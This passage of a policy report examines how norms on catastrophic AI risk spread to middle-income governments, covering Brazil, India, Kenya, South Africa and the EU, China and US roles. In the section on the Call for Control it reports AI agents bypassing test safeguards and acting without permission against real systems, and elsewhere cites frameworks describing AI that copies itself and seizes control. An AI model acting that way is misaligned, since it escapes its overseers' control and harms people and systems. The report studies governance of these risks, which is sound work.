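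Companies can also decline to sign a voluntary code or keep a product out of a market. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's AI code of practice, and Google agreed to sign with a warning about its effects, but Meta had not signed, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The EU's AI Act still binds companies that refuse the code. In 2024, though, Meta withheld a new model from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, and released it elsewhere.

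Political support for the Act has weakened in Europe. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that competition between the great powers seems to have reversed Europe's influence, and describes heavy lobbying by companies and member states to delay the law. This was half right, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026 but on 2 August gained the power to enforce its rules for AI models. It can now evaluate a model and order its recall, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* calls that date an important staging post. Other governments have copied the high-risk rules, which Europe has postponed, and left out the model rules, which it can now enforce.

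Even with a strong Brussels effect, a country like Kenya could get safer models without employing anyone who understands why they are safer, and it would have no say if Europe later relaxed the rules. Iradukunda suggests that a country could take a more active role by recording serious AI incidents under the same categories as the EU's code and sharing them with the AI Office, which can demand information from developers and order changes. As Iradukunda warns, the better-resourced partner would probably set the agenda. The AI Office is also short of staff.

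Some people want to use the code directly as a basis for cooperation. Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* summarises a session at the New Delhi summit that discussed this idea and mentioned loss of control. Crum more modestly expects governments facing uncertainty to watch what others do and borrow the parts that suit them, and expects the EU to learn from them too. The Vietnamese law fits that description better than it fits the Brussels effect.

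### Who wrote the Council of Europe's convention?

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American, and the other six were rich countries. The World Bank now counts only Argentina, Mexico and Peru among the eleven as middle-income. No state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

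Existing ties help explain why some Latin American states negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty, since Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay already belonged to the Council's data-protection convention. But Senegal, Tunisia, Morocco, Mauritius and Cabo Verde also belonged to the convention, and none of them negotiated the AI treaty.

Including more countries in the negotiations might not have changed how the treaty deals with catastrophe. It covers AI systems in general, and Article 16 asks members to assess the risks these systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Schwab and colleagues found that the text doesn't mention loss of control or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Joining brings no money or market access, so governments probably join because they believe in the rights the treaty protects or want to align themselves with Europe's democracies. A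 government could ratify the treaty and enforce it well without considering whether a frontier model might cause a disaster.

### China's documents and China's offers

Chinese policy documents discuss loss of control more openly than most. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, called for AI to always remain under human control and for developing countries to have a larger voice. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2024, lists risks including future AI that could acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people, as well as AI that makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction. A second version followed a year later.

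*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, presents these documents to foreign readers as a response to the danger of losing control of AI. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Most contributors came from Chinese companies and universities, but others included two people from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and a professor from southern Brazil. The paper also criticises countries that use export controls to gain an advantage, so ministry officials who read its warning about AI also read China's complaint about American policy.

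China's practical offers are mostly about development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. That September China announced an action plan that included training for developing countries and aimed to improve infrastructure, skills, data, industrial uses and safety. In December China and Zambia launched a group of supportive states at the UN. Neither the resolution nor the group requires anyone to test a frontier model.

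In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. It has an obvious appeal for governments that had no seat in the network of AI safety institutes or the Council of Europe's negotiations. The organization could spread the warnings about catastrophe in China's own documents. It could equally become another place to discuss data centres, since the offer attracts members whether or not they share that concern.

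In February 2025 China set up an association as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but it placed no binding requirements on Chinese developers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded from interviews and Chinese-language sources that many of the association's experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk. But the association mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models itself, though some of its member institutions did. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think the government backed it largely because China wanted to take part in global discussions.

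A foreign government that accepts the Chinese warning thus has little independent evidence about Chinese models. Many of these have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Once a copy is on a server in Hanoi or Lagos, neither the developer nor Beijing can withdraw it, so any testing has to happen before release. The norm may still spread through the experts, whom ministries in Asia and Africa might trust more than they trust Americans. Singer and colleagues see the association as proof that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems without a treaty.

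### What the United States sells, and on what terms

For a few months in 2025, American export policy reflected concern about AI catastrophe. In January, the Biden administration published a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Companies could get more if they met security standards, which included protecting the files that make up a trained model. Officials justified the rule partly by the danger that hostile states would use advanced AI to develop weapons. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most of it took effect, so any middle-income government that had begun to plan around the standards no longer had a reason to continue.

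President Trump revoked his predecessor's safety order in January 2025 and told agencies to avoid rules that might impede innovation, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Takshashila, aimed to "achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". That month Trump also ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models, software and applications, with help from government lenders. The packages had to include security measures, but only in the sense of protecting the system from hackers.

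American policy still addressed misuse. The Action Plan also told the government's testing centre to examine frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But this was a domestic task, and in September 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. Buyers of the package had no obligation to check the technology, and the United States opposed a joint system for doing so.

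Trade terms add some pressure. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations burdened American technology companies. He was mostly targeting digital taxes and European rules, but a ministry drafting an AI law had to consider the threat too. Older agreements limit what regulators can demand. Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids governments to require access to a program's source code as a condition of sale, but allows them to require it for a specific investigation or inspection. Mexico could ask to see code after an incident, but could not make access a routine condition for every foreign AI product. Testers can still learn a great deal about a model by questioning it, so the clause matters less than it first appears.

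Researchers can't easily measure how much the fear of losing American goodwill discourages governments from regulating AI, because a government that abandons an idea early leaves no draft to study. There is therefore less evidence for this effect than for governments copying European law.

### Companies as senders

Frontier companies have published some of the most detailed accounts of how their products could cause a catastrophe. Several have released the safety frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. An official in Accra can read these frameworks for free. The frameworks contain all three parts of the norm, although each company usually decides whether it has met its own standard.

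The agreements that companies make with governments are about infrastructure and services rather than AI safety. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion plan for Kenya that included a data centre running on geothermal power, work on local-language models, and skills training. The word "safe" in that announcement described cloud services. In October 2025 OpenAI and an energy company signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina worth up to $25 billion. OpenAI's wider programme for governments promised continued work on safety controls, but its published outline gave partner governments no right to examine a model before release.

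The companies that made commitments to the Indian government in New Delhi promised multilingual testing, which was already one of India's priorities. Companies seem to use the safety language that a customer asks for, and few of these customers have asked about loss of control.

Companies also campaign against rules. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, academics and human-rights organisations. Participants said companies increasingly object to checks that are normal in other dangerous industries, calling them barriers to innovation. Speakers from Brazil and India disagreed that safety and innovation must conflict. The summary doesn't name the companies or the speakers, so it is weak evidence about any particular firm. But the group includes technology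 companies and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

Some lobbying over AI laws has nothing to do with catastrophic risks such as weapons or loss of control. Before Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill in December 2024, senators removed social networks' recommendation systems from the high-risk list after objections from industry and opposition politicians. The change protected a business with many Brazilian users. Companies have had little reason to fight rules on systemic risk in most middle-income countries, because few governments there have proposed them.

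A company's warning can also backfire. An official may suspect that a firm calls its product dangerous because it wants to advertise the product's power, or to win rules that smaller rivals and open-weight developers cannot afford to follow. The suspicion may be unfair, since some of these companies' founders worried about catastrophe before they had anything to sell, but it still gives a sceptical minister an easy reason to ignore the warning.

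Governments could use their own purchases to ask for more. Japan's 2026 purchasing guideline requires checks on a generative AI system before release and after major model updates, according to Schwab and colleagues. It applies only to suppliers who want to sell to the government, and Japan introduced it without a new law. Kenya or Argentina could put a similar condition into a data-centre agreement, although a government competing with its neighbours for the investment may be reluctant to ask.

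## What have middle-income governments adopted?

Few middle-income governments have done more about catastrophic AI risk than sign a declaration, and most have not signed one. India has got furthest on the five-step scale, which runs from a signed statement to a duty that a funded agency enforces. It has an AI safety institute, which has no legal powers, and national guidelines that deal with loss of control. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would put duties on AI developers, but none had become law by the latest reports.

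### Who signed the Call for Control?

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal organised by Norway and Finland and published on the Finnish president's website. They wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed test safeguards and broken into real-world systems. In Haas's model, the disclosures would be a shock that makes officials less sure of existing policy.

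The signatories ask for three things:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These must include testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
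3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

At Bletchley in 2023, governments warned of catastrophe but asked little of developers. The Call's signatories, by contrast, want mandatory tests but describe the danger only as "serious risks to safety and security", so a president could sign it without having any threat worse than hacking in mind.

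Five of the 20 countries are among the 103 middle-income states other than China: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. The World Bank's list for the year to June 2026 puts Kenya in the lower-middle group and the others in the upper. Of the five, only Kenya and Türkiye had also signed at Bletchley in 2023. The other six middle-income signatories at Bletchley, including Brazil and India, were not on the launch list, nor were the United States, China, Britain and France.

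By 20 November, 32 states had signed the Call, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News report that does not name the twelve new signatories. Even if all twelve were middle-income, only about one in six middle-income states would have signed.

Some of the five had reasons to sign other than fear of catastrophe. Moldova and Türkiye are candidates for EU membership and gain from aligning with European leaders. Kenya and South Africa lack the means to test frontier models, and the second demand would give them access to testing. The organisers also wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which was close to what the Group of 77 had asked for in July.

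### The Paris Call and the BRICS declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit that produced a second appeal on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the appeal's first signatories. The six states that signed, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, are all high-income. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not.

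The Paris signatories came closer to the full norm than the signatories of the Call for Control. They name as risks loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to independent testing overseen by national authorities. No middle-income government was among the original signatories, but a few may have joined since. Global Issues reports 17 signatory states by 20 November without naming the new ones.

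The Paris group agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of its evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing protocols and risk assessments. These could help governments that never sign. An official in Dhaka, for example, could use them without permission if the ministry had staff who could interpret them.

The BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, India, Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa as well as China and Russia, met in New Delhi nine days before the Call for Control. Its leaders unanimously adopted a declaration (Dash, 2026, *BRICS Summit 2026*). They believe AI offers "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development, according to Zhang (2026) in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. The group had signed a separate declaration on governing AI in 2025, which said that all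 countries have the right to develop and use the technology and that access to it must be fair, according to D'Auria's summary for the BRICS Brasil website. These statements do not acknowledge a catastrophic risk, so signing them does not put a country on the first step.

Presidents Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan attended the BRICS summit in New Delhi, and eight days later both had signed the Call. They evidently saw no conflict between wanting more AI and wanting control over it. This makes BRICS membership alone a weaker explanation for why Brazil and India were not on the launch list.

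### What worried 135 leaders?

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave these figures at a press briefing, Global Issues reports. The 2026 figure is equivalent to roughly 70% of the UN's 193 members.

Gill did not say how many of the 135 leaders who raised AI meant catastrophic risk. Leaders can also be concerned about jobs, faked videos, dependence on foreign companies or falling behind. The Security Council held a meeting on AI that week, so some probably had weapons in mind. By 20 November only 32 states had signed the Call for Control, the most prominent statement on frontier models, so at least 103 of the 135 leaders came from states that had not signed it.

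A researcher could settle the question by reading the speeches, which are public, and counting only those in which the leader described how AI might cause very large harm, through misuse or loss of control. Until someone does this, the rise from three to 135 is good evidence that AI has become a normal subject for heads of government, but weak evidence that the norm has spread.

Gill himself emphasized capacity, pointing out that many countries cannot test models built elsewhere or prepare for incidents. He cited a World Bank figure of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The UN and Barbados planned an AI safety summit focused on this problem, to be held in Bridgetown on 23 November. The main agenda item was a proposed risk-management framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Gill stressed that the framework would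 be neither a treaty nor regulation, so a government could welcome it without taking on any obligation.

### Twenty jurisdictions, six of them middle-income

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on law. For their August 2026 study, they searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer. They wanted rules on general-purpose AI published by 30 July 2026, and looked for four kinds:

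- duties to assess risks to a whole sector or society;
- duties to test models, or to check claims about them;
- bans on certain uses or abilities, and duties to watch for breaches;
- duties to report serious incidents.

When a complete search found no rule of a given kind, the researchers recorded an absence, which distinguishes a country with no rule from one nobody had examined. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. Language models helped extract most of the entries, and a researcher compared each one with the original text.

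The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and 85 of the provisions (22%) are binding. The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills. The difference is clearest in testing and verification, where only six of 136 provisions are binding. Only two of those six, in the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, oblige the company that built a model to evaluate it. In their abstract, the researchers state that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which does not match their own count. By either account, no middle-income country has one.

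The six middle-income countries in the sample are Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Brazil has 18 of the 85 binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction except the EU, which has 26. Brazil's provisions cover courts, elections and crimes. India has one, in its rules for online platforms, and Peru has a criminal statute. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have none. All the binding rules in these six countries therefore deal with harms that their legal systems recognised before frontier models existed.

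Wealth doesn't explain much of this. Japan, Israel and Switzerland have no binding provisions either, and Britain's twelve are all in two laws on online safety and crime. The rich countries in the sample differ from the middle-income ones more in what their governments can do without a law. Japan attaches testing conditions to government purchases, and Britain's institute tests frontier models that companies choose to submit. Among the six middle-income countries, only India has a comparable testing body.

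Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have drafted some of the most demanding rules in the sample. Their drafts and a Chilean bill are the only texts outside the EU that would require developers to do all three of risk assessment, testing and incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues note that countries with large AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules, and ask whether countries with smaller industries propose stricter ones. One plausible reason is that strict duties on developers meet little political opposition where there are few local developers. But bills are also easy to write, and none of the four has passed.

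Schwab and colleagues' sample probably overstates how much middle-income governments as a group have adopted. They chose jurisdictions partly for regional influence and partly for languages the team could read, and they warn against generalising from the sample. They also recorded what documents require, but did not observe whether anyone complies.

### Four governments compared

Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa have each taken a different route. The table gives the step each has reached on catastrophic risk alone.

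| Country | Step reached | Pending or missing | Who supplied the idea | Reason that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | One: signed at Bletchley | Bill waiting in the lower house | A commission of jurists, using a European model | Imitation |
| India | Three: guidelines and a safety institute | No binding duty on developers | Indian academics and officials; Britain for the form of the institute | Persuasion in part, with imitation |
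| Kenya | One: signed at Bletchley and signed the Call | Bill in committee; no institute | The president's technology envoy and foreign partners | Inducement, through status and expertise |
| South Africa | One: signed the Call | No policy or law | Norway and Finland | Unclear |

### Brazil's AI bill is not law

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes in July 2026, claims that Brazil and South Korea "have passed laws". South Korea has done so, but Brazil's bill needs approval from both houses of Congress and then the president, and only the Senate has voted on it.

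- **10 December 2024:** the Senate passed the bill after nearly 200 amendments, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported.
- **17 March 2025:** the Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record.
- **June 2026:** the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and wanted agreement with the Senate first. The deputy responsible for the bill was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*.
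- **July 2026:** Congress put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).
- **1 October 2026:** the Senate's news service described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)).
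- **5 November 2026:** Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, still placed it there.

If Brazil's deputies change the text, the Senate must vote again. The mistake about Brazil matters because the GCSP commentary uses the country as evidence that governments everywhere are converging on the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Without Brazil, the commentary's only evidence from a middle-income state other than China is India's guidance.

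RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* traces Brazil's AI bill to a commission of jurists that worked in 2022. The commission drew heavily on the EU's draft AI Act. The Senate's version of the bill, as Brasil de Fato describes it, sorts AI systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights. The jurists could count as an epistemic community on Cross's broader definition, since they shared a training, a view of the problem and a remedy. They brought a concern about rights to Brazil at a time when the European draft had few rules on general-purpose models.

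The later debate has moved further from catastrophic risk. In June 2026 a Chamber committee approved a separate bill giving consumers a right to human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). In August, experts and officials at a debate wanted the main bill to protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). The main bill would make AI developers pay rights holders, a cause with organised support in Brazil, whereas no comparable group lobbies deputies about biological weapons.

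Even so, the bill would require developers to assess risks before release and to report serious incidents. These duties would take Brazil only part of the way to the fourth step, since Schwab and colleagues found no Brazilian duty to assess loss of control or help with weapons before release. There is also little sign of the second or third step. The bill leaves it to authorities to set the deadline for reporting incidents, and they have not yet done so.

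In 2025 Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, required them to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours and provided for corrective orders. Schwab and colleagues found no other reporting rule outside the EU with both a deadline and a consequence. The council could impose this rule because it already had authority over the courts, but no Brazilian body has that kind of authority over OpenAI or DeepSeek.

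### India has an institute but no duty on developers

India signed at Bletchley, and its AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 go further than any similar document in the other five middle-income countries. According to Schwab and colleagues, the guidelines require human approval before an AI system takes a critical action on its own. They also include one of only four provisions in the sample on testing whether people can override or stop a system. The other three come from the Australian state of New South Wales. India's guidelines thus bring vocabulary about loss of control into national policy, which is the second step.

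A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, who advised on the International AI Safety Report and now sits on the UN's scientific panel, drafted India's guidelines. Of the four countries, India most closely matches Haas's model, because someone who knew the international evidence led the drafting. His role doesn't prove that the evidence persuaded him or the ministry that appointed him. A fair test would compare his earlier views with the final wording and look for drafts in which officials removed or softened a passage.

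The guidelines also differ from the European model, apparently on purpose. Under the plan for a national database of AI incidents, reporting will not lead to penalties, and a committee of the central bank recommended similar tolerance for banks that disclose problems early. Schwab and colleagues call India the only jurisdiction in their sample that treats the lack of a penalty as a design choice. This reasoned difference is evidence against imitation. It also seems that nobody paid or threatened India to adopt the guidelines.

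Imitation more easily explains the institute. India announced it in January 2025, after Britain, the United States, Japan and others had created theirs. Like nearly all of them, it has no enforcement powers. The institute formally puts India on the third step, but it is less certain that its staff spend much time on catastrophic risks, since the testing commitments that officials promoted at the New Delhi summit were about languages.

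India has been more willing to lead meetings than to sign texts drafted by others. Its February summit produced a voluntary declaration with seven pillars, called chakras. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, according to CADE Project's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative* (2026). Participants agreed above all that many people should share the benefits of AI. Leading the summit gave the government standing, and it would have gained little by joining a Nordic initiative as the twenty-first signatory.

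India's computer-emergency team may turn out to matter more than the institute. Its guidelines give organisations six hours to report certain cyber incidents, and officials have added attacks that use AI to the list. If a frontier model helped criminals break into a power company, an Indian agency would hear about it quickly through a procedure that people already follow, but there is no such procedure for warnings about biological misuse.

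### Kenya signs each time

Kenya is the only African country that signed the Bletchley Declaration, joined the testing network as a founding member and signed the Call for Control at its launch. It has a national strategy from 2025, a code of practice and an AI bill that the Senate published in February 2026. Schwab and colleagues found provisions in all four areas they examined but no binding law.

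Under the bill, developers would have to assess risks, a regulator would accredit auditors, and a new Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner would have enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues found only three AI-specific bodies with enforcement powers outside Europe. Two are in the United Arab Emirates, and the third is this office, which does not exist yet. The strategy also promises a channel for reporting serious incidents, which the government has not yet set up.

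Philip Thigo, President William Ruto's technology envoy, is the obvious link between the international meetings and Nairobi. In February Thigo still thought Africa's existential threats lay elsewhere, but in September Ruto signed a call for international control of frontier models. Thigo may have changed his mind after the July disclosures, or Ruto may have had his own reasons. A simpler explanation is that the Call offered evaluation expertise for every region, which Kenya had been asking for, and this points first to inducement.

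But inducement cannot explain everything Kenya has done. It signed the Bletchley Declaration before Thigo had his post and before the offer existed, and its bill would impose duties that no donor has demanded. The bill's system of accredited auditors resembles financial and standards regulation, so its drafters probably borrowed from what they knew. The clearest evidence of conviction would be a Kenyan budget that funds the commissioner's office.

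### South Africa signed with nothing behind it

South Africa was the only jurisdiction of the 20 where Schwab and colleagues found nothing in any area. The government had published a draft national AI policy but withdrew it in April 2026. Five months later, President Ramaphosa signed the Call for Control.

South Africa has experts, including the safety groups in Cape Town and a member of the UN panel in Pretoria, but they work outside government. The checklist drawn from Haas predicts a signature from such a country and perhaps a paragraph in its strategy. South Africa has signed, but the strategy that might have included the paragraph is gone.

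That fits the forecast, but there is no evidence that the Cape Town groups had anything to do with it. Presidents receive many invitations to sign things during the General Assembly, and this one came from two friendly European governments. The next draft of the national policy will be a better test. If it includes testing of frontier models, a reader could check whether anyone on the drafting team came from those groups. If it doesn't, the president's signature probably had no effect on the ministry.

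### Are voters asking for any of this?

Public opinion gives most of these governments little reason to adopt safety norms quickly. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The launch signatories of the Call for Control roughly fit this pattern, since most were European and India and Brazil were absent.

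The match is loose, since Singapore signed and France at first did not. People may also be nervous about AI because they could lose their jobs, not because they fear a catastrophe. Ipsos polls people online, and in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa its respondents are usually more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The results are therefore weak evidence of what rural people who have never used a chatbot think.

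Public excitement about AI does not rule out regulation. Brazilian deputies can vote for payments to journalists or rights for consumers while most voters look forward to better AI, because those measures protect people against harms they can already picture. A minister would find it harder to justify funding tests of foreign models for catastrophic risks, because few constituents have raised that danger and the money would compete with hospitals and schools, which they mention every week.

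## How does the message change on the way?

Everyone who passes on a safety norm rewords it to some extent. A minister who has to defend spending on AI tests to voters worried about hospitals, for example, has good reason to describe the danger in terms those voters recognise. The new wording sometimes persuades people and sometimes leaves out the claim the sender cared about.

### Acharya on rebuilding a foreign norm

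In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Amitav Acharya objected to accounts in which outsiders teach a norm and local governments either learn it or resist. He thought local officials and experts did much of the creative work. His evidence came from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members debated two foreign ideas in the 1990s.

Common security is the idea that rival states are safer planning their security with each other than against each other. An international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme popularised it in 1982, and Europeans attached formal agreements and military inspections to it. Researchers at Southeast Asian think tanks dropped most of the agreements and inspections and combined the rest of the idea with ASEAN's habit of informal consultation. This led to the ASEAN Regional Forum in 1994, where ministers began discussing security with China,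 the United States and Russia.

The other idea was that outsiders may sometimes intervene in a country's internal affairs. In 1998 Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed a mild version that would have let members openly discuss each other's domestic problems when these affected their neighbours. Most members refused because they had built the association on the rule of non-interference.

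Acharya concluded that a foreign norm spreads best when respected local people argue for it and when it strengthens an existing institution without attacking its basic rule. Local advocates then "prune" what does not fit and "graft" on the rest. The institution changes too. ASEAN, for example, gained its first regular security forum with the great powers in 1994.

This suggests looking for existing ministry work that testing AI models could strengthen. A central bank that supervises payment systems, or a drug regulator that reviews other people's laboratory results, could take on part of the work without adopting a new philosophy. India's penalty-free reporting of AI incidents resembles a proposal for its banks and looks like an example of grafting.

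### Merry on the people in the middle

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied the people who do this work. For *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), she followed campaigns against violence towards women from UN meetings to places including Delhi, Fiji, Hong Kong and Hawai'i. She called the go-betweens translators. They explain global norms in local terms and turn local complaints into language that a UN committee or foreign donor will recognise.

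Merry found that some translators copied a foreign programme and changed little except the examples, as organisers elsewhere did with a Duluth, Minnesota, course for violent men. Others mixed foreign and local practice. Women's courts in India, for example, combined ideas about rights with the manner of a village council.

Translators depend on foreign bodies for money and standing, and on their own communities for trust, so either side can suspect them of working for the other. They also face a dilemma, because human rights must sound familiar to persuade people but must challenge existing power to change anything. A translation that makes nobody uncomfortable has probably lost some of that challenge.

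Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has to keep the respect of both foreign testing institutes and colleagues in Nairobi who see other problems as more urgent. Intermediaries also carry ideas back to rich countries. *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, a series from the Washington think tank Brookings, brings in experts from poorer regions to challenge "Western-centric assumptions in AI safety".

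Women in Delhi or Fiji could describe the violence that Merry's translators campaigned against, but AI safety translators have no such witnesses, because nobody in Nairobi or Jakarta has lived through an AI catastrophe. A translator who needs a local victim will find someone who lost money to a faked voice or a job to biased software, and the campaign may shift to those harms.

### A test for distortion

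The norm has three claims, which give three questions to ask of any local version:

1. **Cause:** Does it still trace the harm to misuse of the most capable models, or to people losing control of them?
2. **Scale:** Does it still describe harm far beyond an ordinary product failure?
3. **Remedy:** Does it still expect developers to test for the harm and prevent it, with somebody outside the company checking?

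If the answer to all three questions is yes, the change is localisation, however unfamiliar the wording. If any answer is no and the intermediary has removed or reversed the claim, the change is distortion. Suppose a Kenyan bill required any company whose AI agents can operate a computer to prove, before selling them in Kenya, that they could not be used to shut down the country's mobile-money system. The bill would pass the test even if it never mentioned frontier AI or catastrophe. A law that required the same company to label its chatbot's answers would fail the test, even with "AI safety" in its title.

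A fair test compares the text the sender actually sent with everything the government has published on the subject. Senders weaken the norm too, and a speech may leave out what a law contains. Additions are harmless unless they displace one of the three claims.

The test is stricter than Acharya's idea, because he counted ASEAN's security forum as a success although its founders had cut much of the European model. The test also does not measure whether a policy is good. A government may doubt claims about the scale of the danger, drop them on purpose and still write a sensible law.

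### Four common changes

**"Safety" expands to include other harms.** The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, have written that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". Their concerns include surveillance, discrimination, disinformation and the water that data centres use. They added these harms without dropping existential risk, as they have also called AI an existential threat and proposed institutions modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA.

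However, an official who reads only the first statement learns a definition of safety that covers almost any AI project. The research network founded in New Delhi in February had "AI Safety" in its name and chose its first five projects using a definition about as broad.

**The message keeps the risk but drops the developer's duty.** At a briefing before the Barbados summit, UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that models may come from "a couple of geographies" but that the risk can travel anywhere, Global Issues reported. He offered a framework for countries to use at home, rather than a demand on companies in those few places. This leaves the work to the people exposed to the risk. The United States had voted against the UN's scientific panel, so a proposal for duties on developers would have had a difficult start.

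**The risk becomes a reason for access to computing power.** At a summit hosted by Barbados, its prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems. Participants then proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

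The argument is partly sound. A laboratory needs its own chips to test an open-weight model, but to test a closed model, which runs on the developer's machines, it mostly needs permission and skilled staff. Most of the hours on a regional GPU pool would probably go to building and using AI rather than testing it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, moved from risk to access even faster. In a video message he said that AI was in some ways outpacing safety, and also that it needed to spread more quickly, especially in the Global South. Much of it would spread through cloud services that his company sells.

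News agencies routinely pass on the words of a safety norm without the reasoning. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentions an international initiative to keep frontier models "under human control". It doesn't explain how people might lose that control, so a reader could agree with the phrase but be unable to defend it to a sceptical colleague. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the same summit, 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), has nearly the same headline but omits the phrase.

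An editor with limited space probably cut the point about human control of AI. Politics is an unlikely reason, because Chinese leaders have endorsed such control since 2023. The reporter kept the proposed UN framework and the request for investment, which are easier to explain in a sentence.

### From the Nordic call to Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Barbados, a high-income country with fewer than 300,000 people, spoke there largely for states without AI developers. More than 250 people attended, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society groups. The organisers excluded military uses of AI and devoted one of the two roundtables to access, inclusion and languages.

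UN officials cited the Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control as part of the momentum behind the meeting. Its text, published by the President of Finland, can therefore be compared with what came out of Bridgetown nine weeks later.

| Point | Call for Control, 21 September | Bridgetown, 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| What has gone wrong | AI systems got round test safeguards and entered real systems without permission | AI systems behaved in ways their developers did not always anticipate |
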